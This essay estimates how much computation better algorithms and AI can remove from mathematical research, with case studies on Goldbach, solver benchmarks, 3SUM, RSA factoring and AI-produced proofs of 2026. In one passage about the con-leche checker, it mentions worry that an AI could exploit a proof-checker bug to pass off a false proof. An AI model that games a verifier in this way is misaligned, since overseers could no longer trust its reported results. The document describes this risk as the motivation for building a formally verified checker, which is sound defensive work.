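In 1742 Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler wrote to each other about expressing whole numbers as sums of primes. The ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. For example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved this for every odd number above some constant C. That left finitely many numbers, which a computer could in principle check one by one.

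Proofs like Vinogradov's work by estimating how many ways there are to write a number n as a sum of three primes. The estimate has a main term and an error term, and the proof succeeds only when n is large enough for the main term to exceed the largest possible error. A tighter bound on the error therefore lowers the threshold C and leaves fewer numbers to check by computer.

A proof can also show that C exists without giving its value. The survey *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015) calls a result ineffective if it gives no way to determine C, and effective if someone could work C out by going through the proof again with great care. A computer check needs an actual number. Helfgott (2013), in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true*, lists the values that mathematicians found:

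| Year | Found by | Value of C | Number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Borodzin | 3^(3^15) | About 6.8 million |
| 1989 | J.-R. Chen and T. Z. Wang | 3.33 × 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ | 43,001 |
| 2002 | M.-Ch. Liu and T. Wang | 2 × 10¹³⁴⁶ | 1,347 |
| 2013 | Helfgott | 10²⁷ | 28 |

No computer could have checked every number up to the 2002 value. Fewer than 10³⁰ picoseconds have passed since the universe began, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ protons. If every proton had been a processor doing one check per picosecond, they would have done at most 10¹¹⁰ checks by now. Even if each check had covered 4 × 10¹⁸ numbers, they would have reached only about 4 × 10¹²⁸, and the 2002 value is more than 10¹²⁰⁰ times larger. As Helfgott concluded, only drastic improvements in the mathematics could help.

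He had started working on the problem in 2006. After he brought C down to 10²⁷, the remaining check took about 25 hours on one processor core. The check was this short because other mathematicians had already confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. Subtracting a prime that lies a little less than 4 × 10¹⁸ below an odd number leaves an even number in that range, so the odd number is the sum of three primes. The computer therefore only had to build a "ladder" of primes up to 10²⁷ with no gap wider than 4 × 10¹⁸, which takes about 250 million primes.

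The 25 hours leave out the check of the even numbers and a large computation by David Platt that Helfgott used in the theoretical part of the proof. The proof still needed a lot of computer calculation, but the amount was now feasible.

Over the same period, better computing also extended the range of numbers that machines had checked. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, used about 40,000 core-hours to build a ladder that went well past 10²⁷. The previous explicit check, from 1998, had stopped at 10²⁰. They attribute a factor of 10 million in this 80-billion-fold increase to the better result for even numbers, itself a calculation, and a factor of 10 to more processor time. Faster processors explain at least part of the remaining factor of 800. Theory had a much larger effect, lowering C by a factor of about 10¹³¹⁹ since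 2002.

### Other calculations that ideas shortened

The Catalan conjecture, from 1844, is that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive whole numbers that are both perfect powers. By the late 1970s, according to Hales, theory had reduced it to a finite but hopelessly long search. Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002 using a one-minute calculation, which mathematicians later eliminated from the proof.

Simplifying a proof can shorten its calculation. By 2013 Hales had a simpler version of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, and its calculations took about 20 hours instead of 2,000, although faster computers may explain part of the difference. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than half as many configurations as the original.

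An idea can also shorten a search without replacing it. Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three positive fourth powers. In 1988 Noam Elkies published a counterexample in which the sum is 20,615,673⁴. There are about 10²¹ combinations of three positive whole numbers up to 20,615,673. Elkies used theory to narrow the search, then finished it by computer.

In some of these cases the calculation came first, and the idea that made it unnecessary came later. Richard Lyons predicted in 1972 that a certain finite group exists, and Charles Sims proved it in 1973 using many specialised programs. Mathematicians later found proofs without computers, but anyone who wanted the answer in 1973 needed the programs. The wait for a better idea matters less for an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human, because it could do 20 years of human thinking in about ten weeks.

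### Better algorithms and better hardware

Famous successes don't show how much ideas usually help. Some researchers have measured this by running old and new software on the same machines.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for SAT solvers, the kind of program that settled the Pythagorean triples problem. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 test problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved:

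| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. But if we count a problem as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, each combination solved 124 problems.

New software alone added 41 problems and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. Some new solvers seem to need modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 77 problems on the old computer and 195 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76. Ideas and hardware were therefore partly complements, so their contributions can't be separated and added up.

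Fichte and colleagues warn that other solvers or test problems could give different results. They chose problems that were neither trivial for the new solvers nor too hard for the old ones, and they left out solvers that use many processors at once. The number of problems solved within 15 minutes also doesn't measure how many times faster the solvers became.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured running times instead. They studied linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear formula subject to linear constraints, and mixed-integer programs, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. They isolated the effect of algorithms by running old and new solvers on the same modern computer, and the effect of hardware by running the same code on that computer and on an old Pentium III.

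Better algorithms made linear programs about nine times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. Better hardware made both about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 for mixed-integer programs.

These averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved those in about 104 seconds each. Any speedup calculated with these problems included depends on the time limit. Koch and colleagues found that counting each unsolved problem as taking the full time allowed would give a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

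Most of the large gains came from avoiding work. A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into cases and then splits those further. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases, while a new solver needed only one. Together with faster hardware, that cut the time from 32 hours to less than three seconds. Extra processors can examine more cases at once, but they don't help when there is only one case. They would not have solved many more problems either, since letting the old solvers run for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more.

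The figures may exaggerate progress, because developers tune their solvers on the same collections that researchers use to test them. But progress has continued since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that algorithms and hardware together have made solving mixed-integer programs between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. None of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020, but GPUs now help with linear programs.

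### Algorithms that barely improved

Solvers for SAT and mixed-integer programs have attracted decades of effort, partly because companies use them, so they may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a much wider range in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They found 113 families of algorithms in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains all the exact methods for one problem. They counted an improvement when a new algorithm lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the problem size, n.

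About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone had replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. One such problem is arranging data in the search tree that is quickest to use on average. The obvious method takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth found one whose number of steps grows as n³, and the same year other researchers reduced this to roughly n log n.

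The benefit depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These figures ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 1,000n steps counts as equal to one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65 percent of the families and found that they had not grown systematically. They mention fast matrix multiplication as an exception, because the theoretically best methods have constants so large that nobody uses them.

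A family of algorithms may have barely improved because its algorithm was already the best possible, because the problem received little attention, or because people tried hard and failed. The survey doesn't separate these reasons, so we can't treat the half that barely improved as the share of calculation that better ideas can't reduce. Textbook problems such as sorting also differ from the searches that mathematicians write for a single proof, which only one or two people may have tried to improve.

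### 3SUM and shortest paths

An AI result from October 2026 improved the algorithms for two well-studied problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. For decades, researchers had only found speedups smaller than any power of n, and many adopted the hypothesis that no larger speedup is possible.

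*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. It presents an algorithm that Claude discovered and that Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The algorithm solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995.

Both problems reduce to questions about triangles in a network, and answering those means calculating some of the entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The usual fast methods calculate the whole product by breaking it into smaller and smaller products. The new algorithm skips any smaller product that doesn't contribute to a required entry. Because many of the smaller products contribute to several required entries, the algorithm needs less calculation than either working out those entries one by one or calculating the whole product.

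The new 3SUM algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008. For a list of a million numbers this factor is 1.011, so the number of steps falls by about 1.1 percent. It falls by 1.6 percent for a billion numbers, and by 0.7 percent for shortest paths with a million points. These figures assume that the old and new algorithms have the same constant factor, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants in the new one as enormous. If the constant for 3SUM were only twice the old one, the new algorithm would be slower for any list with fewer than about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

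So the result currently saves no machine time, but it may lead to one that does. The authors expect better exponents and already know of slightly better ones, which they left out to keep the paper simple. The result also gives faster algorithms for many other problems, because researchers had already shown how to convert those problems into these two. They had mostly used the conversions as evidence that the other problems were hard.

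### Factoring RSA-896

In September 2026, Claude sped up a factoring calculation without a new mathematical idea, by adapting existing software to GPUs. The factoring record had stood since February 2020, when a team factored RSA-250. According to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), Eric Lu broke it on 3 September by factoring RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Weis used the adapted software to factor RSA-896.

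The site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes these records as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough. The underlying algorithm was still the number field sieve, so the new software did much the same calculation on more suitable chips. By the standard estimate of that algorithm's running time, RSA-896 takes six or seven times as much work as RSA-250. RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, so RSA-896 would have taken roughly 18,000 core-years on the same processors. The actual run took about 30 GPU-years, which makes each GPU worth about 600 of the older cores. (A GPU costs far more than one core, so the saving in money was smaller.)

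In the formula with parallel calculation, this is an increase in the available hardware, H, rather than a reduction in the calculation. It was possible because suitable GPUs were idle and nobody had rewritten the software to make full use of them. Once the software runs well on the best chips, no more can be saved this way. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048, a number the size of many encryption keys, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At that rate it would take about a trillion GPU-years.

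Better methods may still reduce the calculation needed. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge signatures made with them using less calculation. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### Proving that a calculation is irreducible

To prove that a calculation is irreducible, a mathematician would have to show that every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, takes at least a certain number of steps. Showing that a calculation can be shortened is usually much easier, because it takes only one better algorithm.

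It isn't clear what it would mean to prove that a single yes-or-no question needs a minimum amount of calculation. Heule and colleagues used 35,000 processor-hours to find out that the answer to the Pythagorean triples problem is no, but a program that just prints "no" gives the same answer at once. Computer scientists therefore prove lower bounds on how the number of steps grows with the size of the input for whole families of problems. We can't use these bounds to work out how much calculation one particular theorem needs. We could ask for the shortest proof in a given formal system instead, but a stronger system may allow a much shorter one.

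Some lower bounds are easy to prove. A program that prints a table of a million entries needs at least a million steps. Others hold only for algorithms of a certain type. Before 2026, researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps for any algorithm that learns about the numbers only through certain simple comparisons involving three at a time. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which isn't of this type.

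More general results are rare, but AI may make them more common. Eisele mentions that in November 2026 a research version of Claude found a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials analogous to P and NP, are different. This means the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute some polynomials in VNP grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The result limits a broad type of calculation, but it doesn't determine how many operations any particular case needs.

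A problem may have no definite minimum amount of calculation. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every algorithm can be replaced by a much faster one, and so on forever. These problems are artificial, and nothing suggests that ordinary mathematical searches behave this way.

### When nobody has found a shortcut

People often judge a calculation to be irreducible, without a proof, because nobody has found a way around it. The 3SUM result shows how weak this evidence can be. The algorithm builds on work by Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith from the early 1980s, so the main ingredients had been in print for about 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Claude found the algorithm while working on a problem in cryptography, in a session that produced 16 million tokens without human input.

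Decades of failure to find a shortcut may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a shortcut exists and researchers have a 2 percent chance of finding it each year. After 30 years, there is still a 55 percent chance that they have missed it. Someone who initially gave a shortcut a 50 percent chance of existing should therefore still give it a 35 percent chance. If AIs did the equivalent of another thousand years of searching and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence, though less so if all the copies of an AI kept trying the same kinds of idea.

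Finding one shortcut is also weak evidence that others exist. People publish their successes and rarely their failed attempts, so shortcuts look more common than they are. The improvement to 3SUM was so small that someone who had planned a calculation assuming n² steps would not have to change the plan.

Some problems may be hard for deeper reasons. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the worst-case work for SAT problems in general roughly doubles with each extra variable, and the 2026 result does not affect this hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that 3SUM and shortest paths were already known to have much faster methods in some more powerful theoretical models of computing, but no comparable methods are known for SAT. They think refuting the hypothesis might require other techniques. Even if the hypothesis is true, many individual SAT problems are far easier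 than the worst case, as the progress of SAT solvers shows.

### The effect on the speedup

To see what such improvements could mean for an AI mathematician, suppose each of them applied to the five days of calculation in the 100-day project and took no extra time to find:

| Improvement | Calculation becomes shorter by a factor of | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
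| None | 1 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 3SUM, a million numbers, ignoring constants | 1.011 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9 | 66 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998–2013 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

The improvements in mixed-integer programming took many people about 20 years to find. If all of that work had been thinking, an AI that thought 100 times faster could have done it in about ten weeks. But developers also have to test each version of a solver on hundreds of problems, which takes machine time.

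Better ideas have saved the most calculation when mathematicians needed it only to prove a theorem. They could then change the proof until it needed little or no calculation, as Helfgott and Mihăilescu did. General-purpose solvers have improved by moderate factors on average and by enormous ones on some problems. The savings have been much smaller when people wanted the output of the calculation and had only one good method, as in factoring large numbers.

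For many searches, such as Lam's 1989 search for a projective plane of order 10, nobody knows how much calculation better ideas could save. Lam was unwilling to call his result a proof because a programming mistake could have invalidated it. He wrote that it needed an independent check or, better still, a theoretical explanation. It had neither when Hales described the case in 2013. A theoretical explanation might also settle order 12, but nobody has proved that such an explanation exists.

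## Where the time went in AI-produced proofs of 2025 and 2026

The calculation shares so far come from projects in which people did the thinking. Since 2025, AI systems have done much of it, and a few of their results have published times. Each of these projects has up to four stages: the AI's reasoning, any calculation the problem requires, proof checking, and the work people do to understand the result. Only the required calculation and proof checking count towards s.

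### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses repeated calculation. Its language model, Gemini, writes Python programs that can be hundreds of lines long, and AlphaEvolve creates new ones from those that score best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao of UCLA and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began testing it in January 2025 with Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev of DeepMind.

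By late May the team had tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Each problem took a day or two. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the right field could have obtained any of the results in a few months. If that means three months, AlphaEvolve was 45 to 90 times faster, including the time spent on calculation.

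The day or two covers both Gemini's reasoning and the running of the programs, so it doesn't give a value of s. An invented example shows how large s could be. Suppose a two-day run has 100 rounds, and the programs in each round run side by side for ten minutes before the next round can use their scores. Calculation then takes almost 17 of the 48 hours, and even an infinitely fast Gemini would make the run only 2.9 times faster. More machines would allow more programs per round but wouldn't shorten the rounds. A better model might need fewer rounds, though.

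In another AlphaEvolve project, most of the time passed after the run had finished. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about permutations, the ways to order a set of objects. It ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of Python. Ellenberg and his colleagues then had to work out what the program was doing. He noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of objects was a power of two, and the group found that it was building high-dimensional cubes that nobody had known were there. Their preprint came out on 3 January 2026, two to three months after the run, which had taken less than 1 percent of that time.

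In some cases a person did the checking. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about whether a fast optimisation method by Yurii Nesterov always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, so Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof a few days later. He would still have had to read everything ChatGPT wrote if it had been 100 times faster.

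### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, with around 10,000 agents working at once. It adds that "Lean formalization and verification took an additional 17 hours via GPT‑6 Astra". The 17 hours cover both writing the formal proof and checking it, and OpenAI gives no separate time for the check. Most of that time probably went to writing, since GPT-6 Astra is a language model that translated the argument into Lean, while an ordinary program does the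 checking. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, which holds the Lean code, explains how to build and check the proof but gives no running times.

Some readers took the 17 hours as the time OpenAI needed to verify the proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* describes them this way, and compares them with an old rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 person-hours. That comparison makes sense only if the 17 hours include writing the formal proof. It also compares hours of labour with elapsed time, although many agents may have shared the work.

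Even if Lean had run for all 17 hours, proof checking would have taken 16 percent of the 105 hours. If the final check took less than an hour, it was under 1 percent.

The time the agents spent calculating while they looked for the proof is harder to estimate. They could run code, but OpenAI doesn't report for how long they did. They produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or roughly 41 per second for each of 10,000 agents over 88 hours. If the model can write 100 tokens a second, the agents were writing about 41 percent of the time. They may have spent the rest reading, waiting for each other or waiting for programs to finish. The estimate is crude because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the effort and the model's real speed could be quite different.

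The inference compute was expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". That money paid mainly for thinking, so it doesn't raise s.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as random ones would be. Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof on 20 November 2026, as Lean code without a paper. The code had about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

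Lean checks a proof like this in two steps. First it compiles the code into a fully explicit proof, filling in small steps that the author left to automatic tools. Then a small trusted program called the kernel checks the explicit proof. Compiling the original code took 21 hours on a powerful Amazon cloud machine, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

The kernels were much faster. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks that Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules (the files that make up the proof) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. An independently written kernel called nanoda then accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads (streams of work that a computer handles at the same time), or about 37 thread-hours. Another, con-leche, took three minutes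 and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours.

Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. The explicit proof is a file of more than 61 gigabytes, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. Lean's own kernel, which uses only one thread, was still running when Sutherland updated his page that evening. The software caused this delay, since con-leche checked the same proof in minutes by dividing up the work.

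The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence: the statement in Lean is the right one, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several kernels accept the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code.

The checkers had also become more trustworthy. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one to pass off a false proof. He therefore built con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. An earlier attempt, which justified every step while checking, was too slow to be practical. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof much faster than nanoda, so the added certainty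 took no extra time.

### How much calculation the Riemann proof contains

The Riemann proof doesn't rely on heavy numerical work. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps its components and names tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations. These tools from the theory of numbers and symmetry mostly require reasoning.

The checking times put a firmer limit on how long the calculations take. Lean can accept a result calculated by ordinary compiled code, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms, so the kernels had to repeat every calculation on which the proof depends. The checker con-leche took 3.5 thread-hours for these calculations and all the logic, so the calculations alone can't take longer than that. Calculations made another checker, lean4lean, reach its default step limit in five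 of the 175,187 modules, but it accepted all five once Sutherland raised the limit.

However, a finished proof doesn't contain all the calculation that went into finding it. If a program had spent a month searching for a number with some special property, the proof might contain only the number and a quick check that it has the property. Alpöge and Claude may also have run numerical experiments to test their ideas. Neither such a search nor such experiments would show up in the checking times.

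A week before the proof came out, another Lean project had confirmed the hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes figures of 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer for that project. This checking could never have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros. The general proof covers all of them and takes far less calculation.

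On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines that took even less time to check. Jay reports that it compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer with Mathlib already installed. That is 12 to 24 core-hours, at most a ten-thousandth of what the check up to 10⁸ needed. Volunteers had first tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8 percent of it, far less than the rewrite saved, and their version never compiled.

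The first version was so long partly because it included a great deal of known mathematics that Mathlib lacked. The final argument made up only 6.6 percent of it. If that background theory goes into the library, it won't have to be written or compiled again for the next proof that uses it.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months. If the project took 60 days, the 21-hour compilation that checked the proof was 1.5 percent of it, so speeding up everything else could make the project at most about 69 times faster. With the rewritten proof, checking would take two hours, or 0.14 percent of the 60 days, and the limit would be 720 times.

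These figures could be too low, because an AI that writes Lean compiles its code repeatedly to find mistakes. Those runs also count towards s, and together they may have taken much longer than the final compilation.

### A proof of five pages

In December 2026 an AI-produced counterexample settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

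A specialist can read five pages in a day and explain the idea to others that week, so AI-produced proofs can be readable. The Riemann proof may be long because of the problem itself, or because it follows the first route that Alpöge and Claude found.

Finding a short proof can take a long calculation. Elkies's counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fourth powers fits on one line, although finding it took a computer search. But a program can't check the operators on an infinite-dimensional space one by one, so a long search seems unlikely here.

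### The four stages compared

The table covers the projects with at least some reported times:

| Result | AI's reasoning | Calculation the problem required | Proof checking | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, each of 67 problems | A day or two, including calculation | Not separated from reasoning | Programs scored each attempt | No time reported |
| AlphaEvolve, permutations | One night, including calculation | Not separated from reasoning | No time reported | Most of two to three months |
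| Nesterov's method | Part of 12 hours, then a few more days | None reported | Ryu checked every attempt himself | Ryu followed the proof as it developed |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, plus most of 17 hours for writing the Lean proof | Not separated from reasoning | The rest of the 17 hours | 166-page paper available |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months, together with Alpöge | At most 3.5 thread-hours in the final proof | 21 hours to compile, then 3 to 28 minutes on the fast kernels | Unfinished |

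Nobody has reported the running time of the programs the AIs used while looking for a proof. This is the largest gap in the figures, because long calculations are most likely at that stage.

### Checking and understanding as bottlenecks

Several mathematicians, including Tao, expect checking and understanding proofs to become the bottleneck once AI finds them quickly. The evidence is much stronger for understanding than for checking.

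Machine checking has delayed some results. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced three results on fluid equations from his work with Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), he held back a fourth because its Lean verification hadn't finished. The delay may have included time spent writing the formal proof as well as checking it.

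A successful check is also useful only if it checks the right statement. Torres summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted shortly before the Riemann proof came out. Programs can determine whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Someone has to answer the fourth question, whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but when a new theorem relies on new definitions, a person may have to read them closely.

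A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October 2026 that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but mathematicians who want to rely on the written argument have to check it separately.

Even so, these delays are short by the standards of mathematics. The referees of the 1998 Kepler proof worked for years and then gave up, and the Flyspeck project took another 11 years to produce a formal proof. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. So AI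 can also speed up the checking of proofs written in ordinary prose.

Understanding the Riemann proof will take much longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge had the AI write the argument out in ordinary language, and that he called the result, which was more than 250,000 pages long, "slop". Torres reports that Tao ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves. He thinks this will probably take years, because people "move only at biological speeds".

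AI can do some of this work too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a guide to the proof that he wrote with three AI systems. The first version, dated a day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide is far from complete, since it reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Even so, a year's worth of writing may now take a few weeks, but people still have to read the proof. Jay estimates that the rewritten Lean proof corresponds to a little under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which would take a reader more than four months at ten pages a day.

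### Does understanding count as progress?

Suppose a theorem would normally take nine years to prove, and other mathematicians would then need a year to absorb the proof. If progress means only knowing that the theorem is true, an AI that thinks 100 times faster needs about a month, and only calculation could slow it down. If progress also includes understanding, and people absorb the proof no faster than before, the project takes 1.09 years instead of ten, a speedup of 9.2. A faster AI could not raise the speedup above 10, and a few hours or days of calculation would hardly change it.

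There is a good case for counting only the theorems. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, which Alpöge's proof also covers for one important class of functions. Those that need only what the proof covers became unconditional as soon as it was correct, whether or not anyone had read it. AI systems can also build on each other's work without waiting for mathematicians to digest it. Nearly 100 OpenAI agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which are simpler than the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, can break down. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and they had their own proof by the end of the same week.

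People still contributed to these projects through their understanding of the mathematics. OpenAI's staff saw the Euler result and decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. Alpöge guided Claude for months. If AI mathematicians keep needing this kind of direction, a backlog of proofs that nobody understands could slow the discovery of new ones. Otherwise, people's lack of understanding limits only how much they get out of the mathematics.

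That may be a large loss, since many mathematicians do mathematics in order to understand it. But this limit is different from the one calculation sets, and faster computers wouldn't raise it. The speedup in finding theorems should therefore have a separate figure from the speedup in understanding them.

### Which problems AI solved

The low calculation shares in these cases may come from the choice of problems. OpenAI started with all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI was having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If AI fails more often on problems that need long calculations, the successes make s look too small.

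The Riemann hypothesis partly answers this worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had for decades named it as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. It was therefore already a test before AI solved it. But people chose it because it was famous and hard, and calculation could never have proved it. Solving it is little evidence of how AI would do on a problem like the projective plane of order 12, where the only known method is a search that no computer can finish.

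A fairer test would give AI mathematicians a fixed list of problems for which the best known methods need long calculations. For each problem, researchers would record whether the AI ran the calculation, found a way around it or gave up. Developers may already have some of the data, because an agent's harness starts every program the agent runs and can record how long each one took and whether the agent was waiting for it.

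## How mathematics compares with research that needs experiments

In most sciences, experiments slow research more than calculation does, and forecasters have studied the limit set by experiments more closely. Some of their findings may apply to mathematics.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. To explain why such an AI would still face limits, he compares research to an air force, which gains little from extra pilots if it has run out of planes. He lists five limits:

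| Limit | Example from science | What happens to it in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Programs take time to run |
| Need for data | Physicists lack accelerator data to choose between theories | Calculation supplies the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Some questions may need a long calculation |
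| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials, laws and habits | People still need time to understand results |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | The same limits apply to the chips |

The speed of the outside world matters most in laboratories. Scientists often have to do experiments one after another because each builds on the last, and they can't hurry cells or animals. A mouse pregnancy, for example, lasts about three weeks. Mathematicians also have to wait for their programs to run, and Amodei mentions slow software as something that could hold back the AIs he describes, but computers keep getting faster.

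Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Mathematicians can calculate their data from the definitions, without measurement errors, so when they need more data, they need time to run the calculations.

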